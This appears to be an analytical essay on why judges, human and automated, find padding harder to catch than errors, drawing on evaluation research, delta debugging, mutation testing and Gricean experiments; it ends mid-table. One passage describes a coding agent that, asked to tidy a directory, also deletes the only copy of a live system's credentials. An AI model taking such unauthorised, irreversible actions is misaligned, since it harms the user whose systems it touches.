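# Why detecting superfluous content is harder than detecting false content

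## What superfluous content is, and what "harder to detect" can mean

Superfluous content is any part of a text, program or other work that someone could remove without making the whole worse for its stated purpose. False content is any part that contradicts the source, the facts or the behaviour the task required. Editors and engineers have long looked for both, but language models now produce summaries, answers and code in bulk, and automated judges do much of this checking too. Developers use the judges' grades to help decide how to train the next models, so it matters in practice whether judges and people catch padding as reliably as they catch mistakes.

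Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise the decisions of a team meeting, and gets five sentences back:

1. The new booking page goes live on 3 March.
2. The team will hire a second support engineer.
3. The advertising budget rises to £12,000.
4. Priya reported forty complaints about the old booking page in January.
5. The weekly meeting moves to Tuesday.

In the transcript, the team raises the advertising budget to £10,000, so sentence 3 is false. Sentence 4 is true, but it reports complaints, not a decision.

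A reader can check the budget by searching the transcript for "advertising" and comparing two numbers. Some false claims take longer to check. If the assistant had invented a decision on a subject that never came up, the reader would have to go through the whole transcript to be sure it was absent. A keyword search also confirms sentence 4, about Priya's forty complaints, but it doesn't show whether the sentence belongs in the summary. To judge that, the reader has to go back to the request, settle what counts as a decision, and ask whether the summary would serve the manager just as well without the sentence. If the complaints were the reason for the March launch, a manager who missed the meeting might want to know about them.

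### Redundant, irrelevant and unrequested content

Redundant content is superfluous because it repeats, or follows from, something elsewhere in the output. A sixth sentence announcing that the booking page will launch in March would be redundant. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) similarly defines a response as verbose if and only if it can be cut to fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) without changing its meaning. This definition covers loose phrasing as well as repetition. It does not mention purpose, though, so Priya's complaints would not count as verbose, because they add meaning even if nobody asked for it.

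Irrelevant content is superfluous because it has no bearing on the task's purpose. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, added "irrelevance" to their list of errors in meeting summaries after noticing that existing error types covered missing and incorrect information but not unrelated material. They define it as information unrelated or not central to the meeting's main topics or objectives. Sentence 4 might again pass by that standard, since the complaints may have been central to the meeting. It fails only against the manager's narrower request. They also report that a judge can find redundancy from the summary alone but needs the transcript to find irrelevance or hallucination (a model's inventions and misstatements).

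Unrequested content is text, code or an action that was not part of the task. It overlaps with superfluous content, but the two are not the same. A sentence that repeats a decision is superfluous even if the manager asked for decisions, while a programmer who fixes a bug as requested and adds an unrequested test may have helped the project. For code, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses "extra edits" for changes outside the target functions that the new code does not mechanically require, so a helper function that the new code calls does not count. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, use "over-editing" for the tendency to change more than necessary. They count a block of changed code as needed if undoing it makes the program fail an oracle, which is a check, such as a set of tests, that decides whether a version is acceptable.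 They concede that a block that is not needed to pass the tests may still serve the developer's intent.

Unrequested actions can do damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager when the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place. In one example, a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on the user's machine, to tidy a directory of five files. The agent completes the task by deleting the two junk files, but it also deletes the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

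Each of these definitions depends on the task specification, meaning everything that states what the output is for and what it must and must not contain. *Automatic summarising* ranks purpose as the most important factor in making a summary and divides it into situation, audience and use. It also observes that work on automatic summaries often leaves purpose unstated. This omission does little harm when checking for false content, because £12,000 is the wrong figure for every audience, but it matters a good deal when checking whether the forty complaints are superfluous.

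### Truth and need are separate questions

A sentence can be true or false, and needed or unneeded, in any combination:

| | Needed | Unneeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | The new booking page goes live on 3 March. | Priya reported forty complaints in January. |
| False | The advertising budget rises to £12,000. (The team agreed on £10,000.) | Priya reported four hundred complaints in January. (She reported forty.) |

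A false sentence can still be needed, because the reader may need a correct version of it. The manager asked for the decisions, and the budget was one of them, so the wrong figure should be corrected. Deleting the sentence would leave out a decision the manager asked for. The sentence about the four hundred complaints should be deleted, because it would still be superfluous if a judge corrected the number.

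Grading schemes roughly separate false content from superfluous content. In *HelpSteer2*, a set of rated answers from AI assistants, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave annotators separate boxes to tick for incorrect information, irrelevant information and repetition, and told them that a wrong answer can still be succinct. But the box for irrelevant information falls under the "correctness" rating, and the box for repetition under "coherence". A separate verbosity scale measures length relative to what the user would expect. A long answer scores high on it whether repetition or insightful detail made it long, so a high score doesn't prove that anything in the answer is superfluous.

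Ratings of summaries also mix superfluous content with other faults. In *SummEval* (2020), people rated news summaries for consistency, which concerns the facts, and for relevance, which concerns whether the summary contains all and only the important aspects of the article. A low relevance score can therefore mean that something is missing or that something is superfluous. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) instructs language models that rate summaries to penalize redundancy and excess under relevance, and invented facts under consistency. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) puts relevance and density (substance relative to length) under the usefulness of information, factuality under its quality, and repetition and verbosity under style. Anyone who wants a single figure for superfluous content from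 these schemes has to combine it from several places.

### Who or what does the judging

Human annotators, who are often paid, rate outputs by written guidelines. Developers use the ratings to compare systems and to train automated judges. Wang and colleagues, for example, had at least three annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Code reviewers are engineers who read a colleague's change before it enters the shared code. At Google, one approval confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and a separate approval from a code owner confirms that it is appropriate for that part of the codebase.

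Automated judges differ considerably in what they can take into account. A language model used as a judge receives an output along with judging instructions and returns a verdict or a score. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) explains that such judges are used because expert evaluation, though the gold standard, is too expensive and slow. A reward model is trained to score outputs, and its scores are used to train another model. The HelpSteer2 reward models, for instance, produce one number for each of the five attributes that the annotators rated.

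The code-execution check in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) runs a program and accepts it if it passes every test case supplied with the problem. The paper uses such checks both as training rewards and to measure correctness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes graders of this kind as fast, cheap and reproducible but lacking in nuance. According to the guide, coding agents are usually evaluated with tests for correctness and a language model that assesses the overall quality of the code. For its own coding agent, Anthropic added separate evaluations for concision and, later, for over-engineering.

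### Four meanings of "harder"

In the simplest sense, superfluous content is harder to detect than false content if a judge misses more of it. To test this, an experimenter could give a reader summaries containing ten false sentences and ten superfluous ones, and count how many of each the reader marks. The experimenter needs to know which sentences are faulty, either by planting them or by having another judge identify them.

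"Harder" can also mean that judges agree less on what counts. Two readers with the transcript in front of them will both reject £12,000, but one cuts Priya's complaints while the other keeps them as context. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and ambiguity in the specification adds noise to the scores. Tighter instructions might therefore reduce disagreement over superfluous content. If the disagreement persists under careful instructions, it probably has a more basic cause than their wording.

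A judge may also notice the unneeded part but penalize it only slightly. One worked example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines uses a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" and a full sentence saying the same thing both get top marks for correctness, but the full sentence gets a higher verbosity rating and one point less for helpfulness. A small penalty may well be right, since an extra sentence takes a reader a few seconds to read, while a false budget figure can cost money. The small penalty is a judging error only if the people who commissioned the grades wanted excess to count for more. Length bias, in which the judge scores longer outputs higher whatever the added text contributes, is a clearer failure.

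Finally, checking for superfluous content may take more work. A judge could find every superfluous part, and agree with colleagues about all of them, but need three times as much reading as it takes to find the false parts. With code, the extra work is easy to count. One run of the tests shows whether a change made of twenty blocks passes. Checking whether it still passes without each block takes twenty more runs.

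Researchers measure difficulty of detection in different ways. Studies of annotators tend to report how often they agree, experiments with planted faults report how many are missed, and tests of reward models report the scores the models give. A result on one measure does not imply the same result on another. For example, a reader can spot every padded sentence in a text and still give it full marks.

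### Precision, recall and kappa

Precision and recall describe how well a judge finds faults. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the judge flags. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are superfluous, and a judge flags 8 sentences, 6 of them correctly. Precision is then 6 out of 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Neither number means much alone. A judge who flags all 100 sentences has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, while one who flags only a single, obviously superfluous sentence has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%.

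Both figures depend on the list of real faults. A wrong budget is on the list because it contradicts the transcript, but a superfluous sentence is usually there because someone thought the reader didn't need it. If people disagree about what the reader needed, a judge with low recall may have missed superfluous sentences or may only have had a different opinion.

Agreement needs its own measure, because two annotators who marked sentences at random would still agree on many. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

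κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 sentences as superfluous. They both mark the same 12 and both leave 72 alone, so they agree on 84 and p_o is 0.84. By chance they would both mark a sentence 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both leave it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Put another way, they disagree half as often as chance would have them disagree. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

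Kappa is sensitive to how common the label is. If the same annotators mark only 10 sentences each, with 2 in common, they again agree on 84 of the 100, but chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.11. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that when a label is rare, agreement on the unmarked cases dominates the raw percentage, and that looking at the marked cases separately is often more informative. Shaib and colleagues caution that a rare category can make kappa look poor, and they also report a second statistic. A lower kappa for superfluous than for false content is therefore weak evidence that superfluous content is harder to detect if one of the two is much rarer in the sample.

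The claim can be tested by giving the same judge, working from the same specification, false and superfluous parts of similar size and frequency. "Harder to detect" can mean that the judge misses more of the superfluous parts, agrees less with other judges about them, penalises them less, or spends more effort checking them. The result may well vary with the judge and the task, and in some cases false content could be harder to detect. For example, if the instructions allow only a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question, anyone can see at a glance that a paragraph is too much, but checking whether "No" is true still requires reading the source.

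## The logical argument: counterexamples, removal and the task specification

The main reason to expect superfluous content to be harder to detect than false content is that a judge has to show that nothing the reader wanted depends on it. A judge can show that the advertising budget in the meeting summary is wrong by pointing to one line of the transcript. No single line is enough to show that the sentence about Priya's forty complaints is superfluous, because the judge has to check the sentence against everything the manager wanted from the summary.

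A tester can show that a program is faulty by finding one input that makes it give a wrong result. To show that part of a program is superfluous, the tester has to check that the program still meets every requirement without that part.

Showing that a part is needed is much easier than showing that it is unneeded, because it takes only one example of something that breaks when the part is removed. One example can also prove a claim false, but it can't prove that a program is correct on all inputs or that a part of it is unneeded. Someone looking for padding therefore has to rule out every case where removal would break something, whereas someone looking for errors needs only one counterexample.

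### The removal test

Goel and colleagues write the removal test as a formula. Let S be the whole output, u one of its parts, and O an oracle that returns 1 if it accepts an output and 0 if it rejects it. Provided that O(S) = 1,

n(u) = 1 − O(S without u).

So n(u) is 1 if part u is needed and 0 if it isn't. We require O(S) = 1 because an oracle that rejects the whole output may also reject the output without u for reasons unrelated to u.

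They illustrate the removal test with a function that turns text into a date. The function should return an empty result for empty text, but it raises an error instead. An agent's patch makes four changes: the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed local variable and a line that writes to a debugging log. The task's one test passes empty text to the function. Undoing the fix makes this test fail, but undoing any one of the other changes does not, so only the fix counts as necessary. This result is more reliable for the renamed variable, which doesn't affect what the program does, than for the type check, which might matter for an input the test doesn't cover.

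The test is harder to apply when two parts convey the same information. Suppose the meeting summary contains sentence a, "The new booking page goes live on 3 March", and sentence b, "Customers can start using the new booking page on 3 March". Let the oracle be a colleague who reads the summary and tries to list every decision.

| Removed | Can the colleague list every decision? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
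| a | Yes | n(a) = 0 |
| b | Yes | n(b) = 0 |
| a and b | No | n(a and b together) = 1 |

If two sentences in a summary both give the launch date, either can be deleted, but not both. A judge who tests each sentence against the full summary will find both unneeded, and deleting both removes the date. The judge can avoid this by deleting one sentence and then retesting the other, because a verdict that a sentence is unneeded holds only for the surrounding text in which it was tested. Judging false content rarely requires this retesting, because a sentence that gives the wrong date is still wrong after the other sentence is deleted.

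Testing one removal at a time can also cause the opposite error, marking superfluous content as needed. Suppose a program adds 5 to a total on one line and subtracts 5 on a later line, and nothing uses the total in between. Removing either line alone gives the wrong total, so the test marks both as needed, even though removing both would not change the result. Goel and colleagues, who undo one block of code at a time, list such interactions among the limits of their method.

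### Counting the removals

A judge can remove one sentence at a time from a five-sentence summary in five ways. To catch every interaction between sentences, the judge would have to try removing every combination: 5 single sentences, 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four, and the whole summary, for a total of 31 (2⁵ − 1). Each extra sentence roughly doubles that number.

| What the judge tries removing | 5 parts | 20 parts |
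| --- | --- | --- |
| One part at a time | 5 | 20 |
| One or two parts at a time | 15 | 210 |
| Every combination | 31 | 1,048,575 |

A computer can run 31 quick tests almost instantly, but a person has to read 31 versions of the summary. The colleague who acts as the oracle is also really useful only once, because after reading the launch date in one version, they will remember it when reading the next. Jia and Harman write in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that even in ordinary software testing, checking whether outputs are right is often the most expensive part of the work.

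*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, a well-known way to shrink an input that crashes a program without trying every combination of deletions. The input's job is to cause the crash, so the oracle accepts a shortened input if the program still crashes on it. The algorithm cuts the input in half and tests each half. If neither half causes the crash alone, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece as well as everything except that piece. Whenever a smaller input still causes the crash, the algorithm continues from that input. It stops when it can't remove any single piece without losing the crash.

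The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one part makes the oracle reject what remains. Zeller settles for this property in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the same paper, because finding the smallest possible input would require testing every combination. The algorithm needs at most n² + 3n tests for n parts, or 460 for twenty parts. If one part causes the crash by itself and every input containing that part also crashes, it needs at most 20 tests for 1,024 parts.

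A 1-minimal output may still be longer than necessary. For example, the two lines that add and subtract 5 would both survive. The order of removal can matter too. Suppose one sentence gives both the launch date and the decision to hire an engineer, a second gives only the date, and a third gives only the decision. If the judge deletes the combined sentence first, the other two become necessary, and the summary keeps two sentences when one would have been enough. Removal also doesn't find shorter wording for a sentence that has to stay.

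Delta debugging works well in practice. Zeller used it to reduce an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when a user printed it to the one line responsible, which took 57 tests. In a separate run of 82 tests, it cut 95 recorded user actions to three: opening the print dialog, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print". Both runs together took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer. A simple program could identify nearly all of the input as superfluous without human judgement because the specification was only that the crash occur, which a machine could check in seconds.

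### Why no procedure works for every program

Most code has a more complicated specification, so a natural substitute is to check whether the program behaves exactly the same after the part is removed. No procedure can determine this for every program, even with unlimited time.

Suppose, for example, that a program receives a number n, runs another program Q for n steps, and prints 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 if it has not. A programmer wants to know whether the part that runs Q can be deleted so that the program always prints 0. If Q finishes after five million steps, the input 5,000,000 proves that the part is needed. If Q never finishes, the part is superfluous, but no number of trial runs can prove it, because Q might still finish within some larger number of steps. A procedure that could decide every such case could also decide whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan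 Turing's work of 1936 established that no procedure can do that for all programs.

The problem comes up daily in mutation testing, in which engineers make small changes to a program, such as replacing > with ≥, to see whether its tests fail. Some of these changes, called equivalent mutants, don't affect the program's behaviour, so no test can expose them. Jia and Harman explain that detecting all of them automatically is impossible for the reason just given. When every test passes on the changed program, the tester can't tell whether the change is harmless or the right test is missing, as Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) describe in *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*. A programmer who deletes a line and sees every test pass has the same problem.

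A procedure can still be useful if it is sometimes inconclusive. Kintis and colleagues compiled the original and the changed program and compared the resulting machine code (or bytecode, for Java). If the two are identical, the change doesn't affect what the program does. This check found about 30% of the known equivalent changes in a set of C programs and 54% in a set of Java programs.

Language models can find more, but without the compiler's certainty. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), Shu, Tian and colleagues trained small models for the task. Their best models reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 92% on C and 87% on Java, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent changes. GPT-4, now an old model, scored only 54% on Java with instructions but no examples or special training. Models may also be biased toward answering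 "not equivalent". *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports this bias on pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems. A model with this bias would tend to keep code that could be removed.

Another practical method is differential fuzzing, which runs both versions of a program on large numbers of generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. Like any testing, it can show that the versions differ but not that they are equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, applied it to 4,368 rewrites by six language models and found that a rewrite can pass the existing tests and still change the program's behaviour.

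Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, give an example of this asymmetry. They showed two models a program that draws a fractal and a faster version of it, and asked whether the two were equivalent. Both models correctly answered yes, but their explanations were flawed. Claude Opus 5.5 stated that two variables hold the same values in both programs each time a certain loop repeats. Tracing one run refuted this, because at one point the variables were 0 and 0 in the original and 5 and 0 in the faster version. GPT-6.1 Sol's explanation left out a step. No single run could supply it, because the step has to hold in every state the programs can reach.

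The researchers then asked five models to write their arguments as proofs that software could check, for 200 pairs of equivalent programs. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs without feedback and 80% after the models had used its error reports to revise them. The two strongest models got above 97%. These were small programs in two purpose-built languages, so the results may not hold for changes to a large codebase. But they weaken any argument that a problem must be hard in practice because it is undecidable. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but most deletions that a reviewer has to consider don't resemble the program that runs Q.

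### Need depends on the specification

A judge with unlimited computing power would still need to be told what the output is for, because whether a sentence is needed depends on who is reading. Suppose the meeting summary, which gives the wrong figure for the advertising budget, goes to a finance officer and a support engineer. The figure is wrong for both readers, but only the finance officer needs the sentence about the budget.

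In the formula, this dependence is part of O. Zeller shows how much it can matter with an experiment on programs that crashed when given random characters. One 10,000-character input crashed the typesetting program TROFF. When the oracle accepted any crash, delta debugging reduced the input to 3 characters. When the oracle required a crash at the same place in the program, reached through the same chain of function calls, 393 characters had to stay. So 390 characters were superfluous under the first oracle but needed under the second. Zeller adds that even stricter comparisons would keep more characters, until almost the whole original input counted as needed.

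The tests that programmers write for a task can be too lenient in the same way. When Goel and colleagues ran the removal test on patches by human developers, the task's own tests marked 434 of 1,317 blocks of code as unneeded. The researchers then had a language model write further checks for 432 of these blocks, and removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 363 cases. This shows that a removal test that relies on ordinary tests can greatly overstate how much code is superfluous, though the developers may not have needed all 363 blocks, since some changes in behaviour may not matter to anyone.

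Software engineers split a specification into a postcondition, which states what must be true when the task is done, and a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. If someone asks an assistant to move a meeting to Tuesday, the postcondition is that the meeting is on Tuesday, and the frame condition is that the other meetings, the guest list and everything else in the calendar stay as they were.

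The frame condition is hard to write down. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) traces this difficulty, known as the frame problem, to the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. They were trying to prove by logic that one person could telephone another, and found they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because nothing in the description of looking up a number implied this. With 10 possible actions and 50 facts about the world, a full description might need 500 statements about what does not change. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem in software, where an engineer wants to specify that a procedure changes only what it has to.

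One shortcut is to list the permitted changes and forbid all others. McCarthy and Hayes suggested a version of this. It works if the list is complete, but real systems make many small changes that nobody thinks to list. For instance, a payment request comes with an identification number and a timestamp, and a rule that forbids every unlisted change would reject a valid request. Abrich's checks therefore ignore such fields, but someone has to decide which changes are harmless and may well forget some.

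The opposite mistake is to check only the postcondition. In one task that Abrich examined, an agent has to send payment requests to the coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. If the agent sends the last one twice, the grading program still passes the result, because it checks that each new request matches an expected share but doesn't count the requests.

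Even the shortcut is hard to apply to prose. A manager who asks for "the decisions" might also welcome a deadline or the name of the person responsible, but "include nothing else", taken literally, would forbid both. The manager also couldn't list everything to leave out, because a summary could contain endless true but irrelevant things. People who make requests rely on the other person's sense of what is useful, and a judge has to reconstruct that sense afterwards.

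### Objections to the argument

Truth can be as hard to establish as superfluity. The claim that the program that runs Q never prints 1 is true only if Q never finishes, and no general procedure can decide that. Proving that a program has no errors is therefore difficult for the same reason as proving that part of it is unneeded. To certify that an output contains no errors and no padding, a judge has to defend two universal claims, that nothing else is wrong and that nothing else can be removed. For individual findings, an error can often be shown with specific evidence, such as the line with the correct budget, while showing that a part is superfluous requires a separate universal claim for each part.

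Many false claims don't come with such evidence either. Like an invented decision, the claim "Someone at the meeting objected to the budget" can be refuted only by reading the whole transcript. A claim about causes, such as that customers complained because the old page was slow, may be impossible to check against any available source. Inventions of this kind are not much easier to detect than superfluous content. The remaining difference is that the reader has the whole transcript, whereas nobody has written down everything the manager might want to know.

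Some superfluous content is easy to prove superfluous. If a summary gives the same sentence twice, a judge can point to the first copy and delete the second. A compiler can often identify code that the program never reaches, such as a line directly after a return statement, without running the program. A length limit is less helpful, because a judge who sees five sentences when the manager asked for four knows that the summary is too long but not which sentence to cut.

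A more serious objection is that a sufficiently complete specification turns superfluous content into an ordinary error. Abrich added a check to the payment task requiring exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, so a simple count caught the duplicate. A similar check fixed a task in which the agent could add the same song to a playlist queue twice. Across the variants of both tasks, the amended graders rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct ones. Once the specification requires exactly one request, an extra request violates it, and a single example is enough to show the error. On this view, the asymmetry depends largely on what the specification leaves out.

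### What survives

The objections rule out the strongest version of the claim, that superfluous content is inherently harder to detect than false content. A narrower argument, about what happens when the task specification is incomplete, still holds.

An oracle is like a checklist. If someone adds a forgotten item, every output that failed the old list also fails the longer one, so an error is still an error. A part that was needed is also still needed, as long as the whole output passes the longer list. But a part that was unneeded may turn out to be needed, as most of the TROFF input did when the oracle became stricter. We therefore have to assume that the checklist is complete to call a part unneeded, whereas to call an output false we only have to assume that the item it failed was correct.

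A judge searching for errors will therefore miss some if the checklist omits an item, whereas a judge testing what can be removed will flag parts that somebody needs if it omits a requirement. Deleting those parts does damage, so a judge who is aware of this risk has good reason to leave doubtful parts alone, and will then miss more superfluous ones. The judge will also miss superfluous content if the checklist omits what must stay unchanged, because extra actions such as the duplicate payment request will go unnoticed.

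If this argument is right, superfluous content should be much harder to detect than false content when the request is open-ended and the parts depend on one another. There should be little or no difference when the specification is complete and a machine can check it with little computation. But the argument is about proof, and people seldom prove that a sentence is superfluous before crossing it out. An experienced editor guesses what readers will want, often within seconds, and we can't work out by logic alone how often that guess is right.

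## Experiments on how people judge unneeded words, parts and code changes

Psychologists have mostly studied these quick judgements with single sentences, where an experimenter can identify exactly which words the listener doesn't need. Much of the work starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation assume each other to be cooperative. Two of his rules, the maxims of quantity, are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more than that.

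If there are two apples on a table, "pass me the apple" breaks Grice's first maxim of quantity, to give enough information, because the listener can't tell which apple to pass. If there is only one, "pass me the big apple" breaks the second, to give no more information than needed. The listener will pass the right apple anyway, but may wonder whether there is a smaller one somewhere. Grice called the second maxim disputable, and psychologists have since argued about whether people follow it at all.

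### Ratings and eye movements

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, first showed ten students pictures of four things, such as a frog, a box, an apple on a towel and an empty towel, and asked them to tell someone across the table how to move the apple. When there was only one apple, "put the apple in the box" was enough, but on 30% of trials the speakers added a detail the listener didn't need, as in "put the apple on the towel in the box". When there were two apples and the detail was necessary, they gave it 98% of the time.

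According to the researchers, the speaker thinks of the apple as "the apple on the towel" because it is the only object in the picture that sits on another. On this account, the shorter sentence takes more mental work than the longer one, because the speaker has to realise that the listener doesn't need to hear about the towel and then leave it out.

Another 22 students saw pictures from before and after a move, heard a recorded instruction and rated it from 1 (incorrect) through 3 (adequate) to 5 (could not be better). For moves to the box, the concise instruction averaged 4.91 and the over-described one 4.30, a statistically significant difference. For moves to the second towel, the over-described instruction was rated higher, but only because "put the apple on the towel" is a strange thing to say about an apple that is already on a towel. The researchers changed this to "on the other towel"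 and ran the experiment again. The concise instructions now averaged 4.69 and 4.64 and the over-described ones 4.41 and 4.21, a difference that was not significant.

Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners do not judge over-descriptions any worse than concise instructions. That seems a little strong, because the over-described version scored lower in every fair comparison. It may be safer to say that listeners rated over-descriptions slightly lower. Leaving out a detail that the listener needed lowered ratings much more, to an average of 2.80, compared with 4.35 for the complete instructions.

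In a third experiment, students wore an eye tracker while they followed the instructions with real objects. When they heard "put the apple on the towel in the box", they glanced at the empty towel, as if the apple were going there, and looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than they did after the short instruction. They almost always moved the apple correctly and seemed unaware of the glance.

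So the extra words hindered the students in a way that hardly showed in the ratings. But the glances don't prove that the students recognised the words as unnecessary. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute the glances to grammar, because "put" requires a destination and "on the towel" is the first phrase that could supply one. They also suggest that people in rating tasks may assume, as a rule of thumb, that more explicit instructions are better. If so, these raters had something close to a length bias.

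### The reply by Davies and Katsos

Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, argued that the design of these experiments made extra words look useful. The pictures were complicated and contained two identical towels, and the apple on its towel stood out. The rating scale may also have contributed, since a listener who takes 3 to mean "adequate" might give a 4 or 5 to anything that offers more than the minimum.

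In their first experiment, they used similar pictures and asked 24 students to rate how natural each instruction was, from 1 to 5. They also timed the answers.

| Instruction | Example | Mean rating | Mean time to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | "Put the peg on the other glove" (one peg) | 4.71 | 1,907 ms |
| Over-informative | "Put the peg on the glove on the other glove" (one peg) | 4.10 | 1,890 ms |
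| Long, but every word needed | "Put the button on the sponge on the sock" (two buttons) | 4.26 | 2,033 ms |
| Under-informative | "Put the button on the sock" (two buttons) | 3.28 | 2,829 ms |
| False | Names the wrong object | 1.53 | 2,065 ms |

The over-informative instructions scored 0.61 points lower than the concise ones, and this time the difference was significant. The false instructions scored 3.18 points lower, a drop about five times as large.

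However, at least part of the penalty may have been for length or awkwardness rather than for superfluous words. Long instructions scored only 4.26 even when every word was needed, which is not significantly different from 4.10. The students also answered as quickly as they did for concise instructions, which gives no sign that the extra words made them hesitate. Davies and Katsos acknowledge that the evidence from this experiment is not robust.

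Their second experiment used much simpler pictures. Another 24 students saw four separate objects and heard one character ask another to pass one of them, for instance "pass me the closed bag" when there was only one bag. The researchers had first asked 31 people to name each candidate object and dropped those that most people described with an adjective anyway, such as a broken cup, which 88% of descriptions called "broken". Leaving out such an obvious feature might have sounded odd even though the listener didn't need it.

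With these pictures, requests with an unneeded adjective averaged 3.95, against 4.87 for concise requests and 4.70 for requests in which the adjective was necessary. So the students were now clearly reacting to the adjective being unnecessary, not just to its presence. They also took longer to respond to these requests, averaging 1,421 milliseconds, compared with 929 for concise requests and 1,194 for ungrammatical ones such as "pass me the cup plastic". Davies and Katsos tentatively suggest that listeners spend the extra time looking for a reason for the adjective. This would make sense, because a listener can hear that "the cup plastic" is wrong without looking at the picture, but has to check for a second bag before deciding that "closed" is unnecessary. The second experiment included no false requests, so we can't tell whether those would have been quicker to judge.

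Speakers were also more concise with simple pictures. In a third experiment, only 81 of 960 requests (8%) contained an unneeded detail, most often a colour. These speakers had time to look over the whole picture before learning which object to ask for, and this may have helped them plan.

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* (2013) that they had never meant to say people are completely insensitive to the maxims, and they disputed the criticisms of their method. The two teams' results are fairly close. Both found that unneeded words lowered ratings by about 0.3 to 0.9 of a point, except in the comparison spoiled by the odd towel instruction. The drop was largest with the simplest pictures, where a listener could see almost at once that there was only one bag.

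### When an unneeded word helps

All of these experiments count a word as unneeded if the listener could identify the object without it. Rubio-Fernandez (2019), in *Overinformative Speakers Are Cooperative*, argues that speakers also try to help the listener find the object quickly, which this definition leaves out. If a table is covered with objects of different colours, a listener may find the only cup faster after hearing "the red cup" than after hearing "the cup".

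In the first of four experiments, speakers added a redundant colour word more often when it could help the listener search, and didn't add one when the listener already knew the target's shape. English speakers also added redundant colour words more often than Spanish speakers. This fits the explanation, because an English colour word comes before the noun, in time to guide the search, whereas a Spanish one usually comes after it.

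On this view, "red" is superfluous if the purpose of the request is to identify the cup, but not if it is to help the listener find the cup quickly. A rater who gives full marks to a request with an unneeded colour word may therefore have noticed the word and approved of it. Low penalties in these experiments are weaker evidence of poor detection than they seem, because raters and experimenters may have had different purposes in mind.

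### Pragmatic tolerance

The form of the question also affects how perceptive people seem to be. Katsos and Bishop (2011) showed this in *Pragmatic tolerance*, using statements that give too little information. In one cartoon, a mouse picks up all the carrots, and Mr Caveman, a character learning English, says that the mouse picked up some of the carrots. This is true but leaves out something important.

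The researchers asked 20 five- and six-year-olds whether incomplete statements like this were right or wrong. The children rejected only 29% of them, but more than 95% of false statements. Eighteen other children of the same age all noticed the fault when they could reward Mr Caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. Sixteen of them consistently gave the huge strawberry for complete statements, the big one for incomplete statements and the small one for false statements. The other two usually gave the small strawberry for incomplete statements.

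Katsos and Bishop call this pragmatic tolerance, meaning that people notice a statement is unsuitable but don't think this is serious enough to reject it. Adults can be tolerant too. All 20 adults objected to the incomplete statements when asked if these were right, but some objected with answers like "yes, but he also painted the heart". With the strawberries, adults gave the middle reward every time.

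People could easily notice superfluous content and still accept it, because a padded statement is usually true. An experimenter who asks only whether an answer is acceptable would then wrongly conclude that they hadn't noticed the padding.

In *Children's and Adults' Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims and to the Maximize Presupposition*, Panzeri and Foppolo (2021) asked 36 Italian adults to award a gold, silver or bronze medal to each answer given by a boy called Bruno. Some of his answers were wordy.

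| Bruno's answer | Example | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and suitable | He likes tea with lemon and sugar. | 95.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Wordy | His snack was "a fruit with yellow peel and that monkeys really like". | 30.6% | 66.7% | 2.8% |
| Incomplete | He drew a dog. (He also drew a cat.) | 3.5% | 84.0% | 12.5% |
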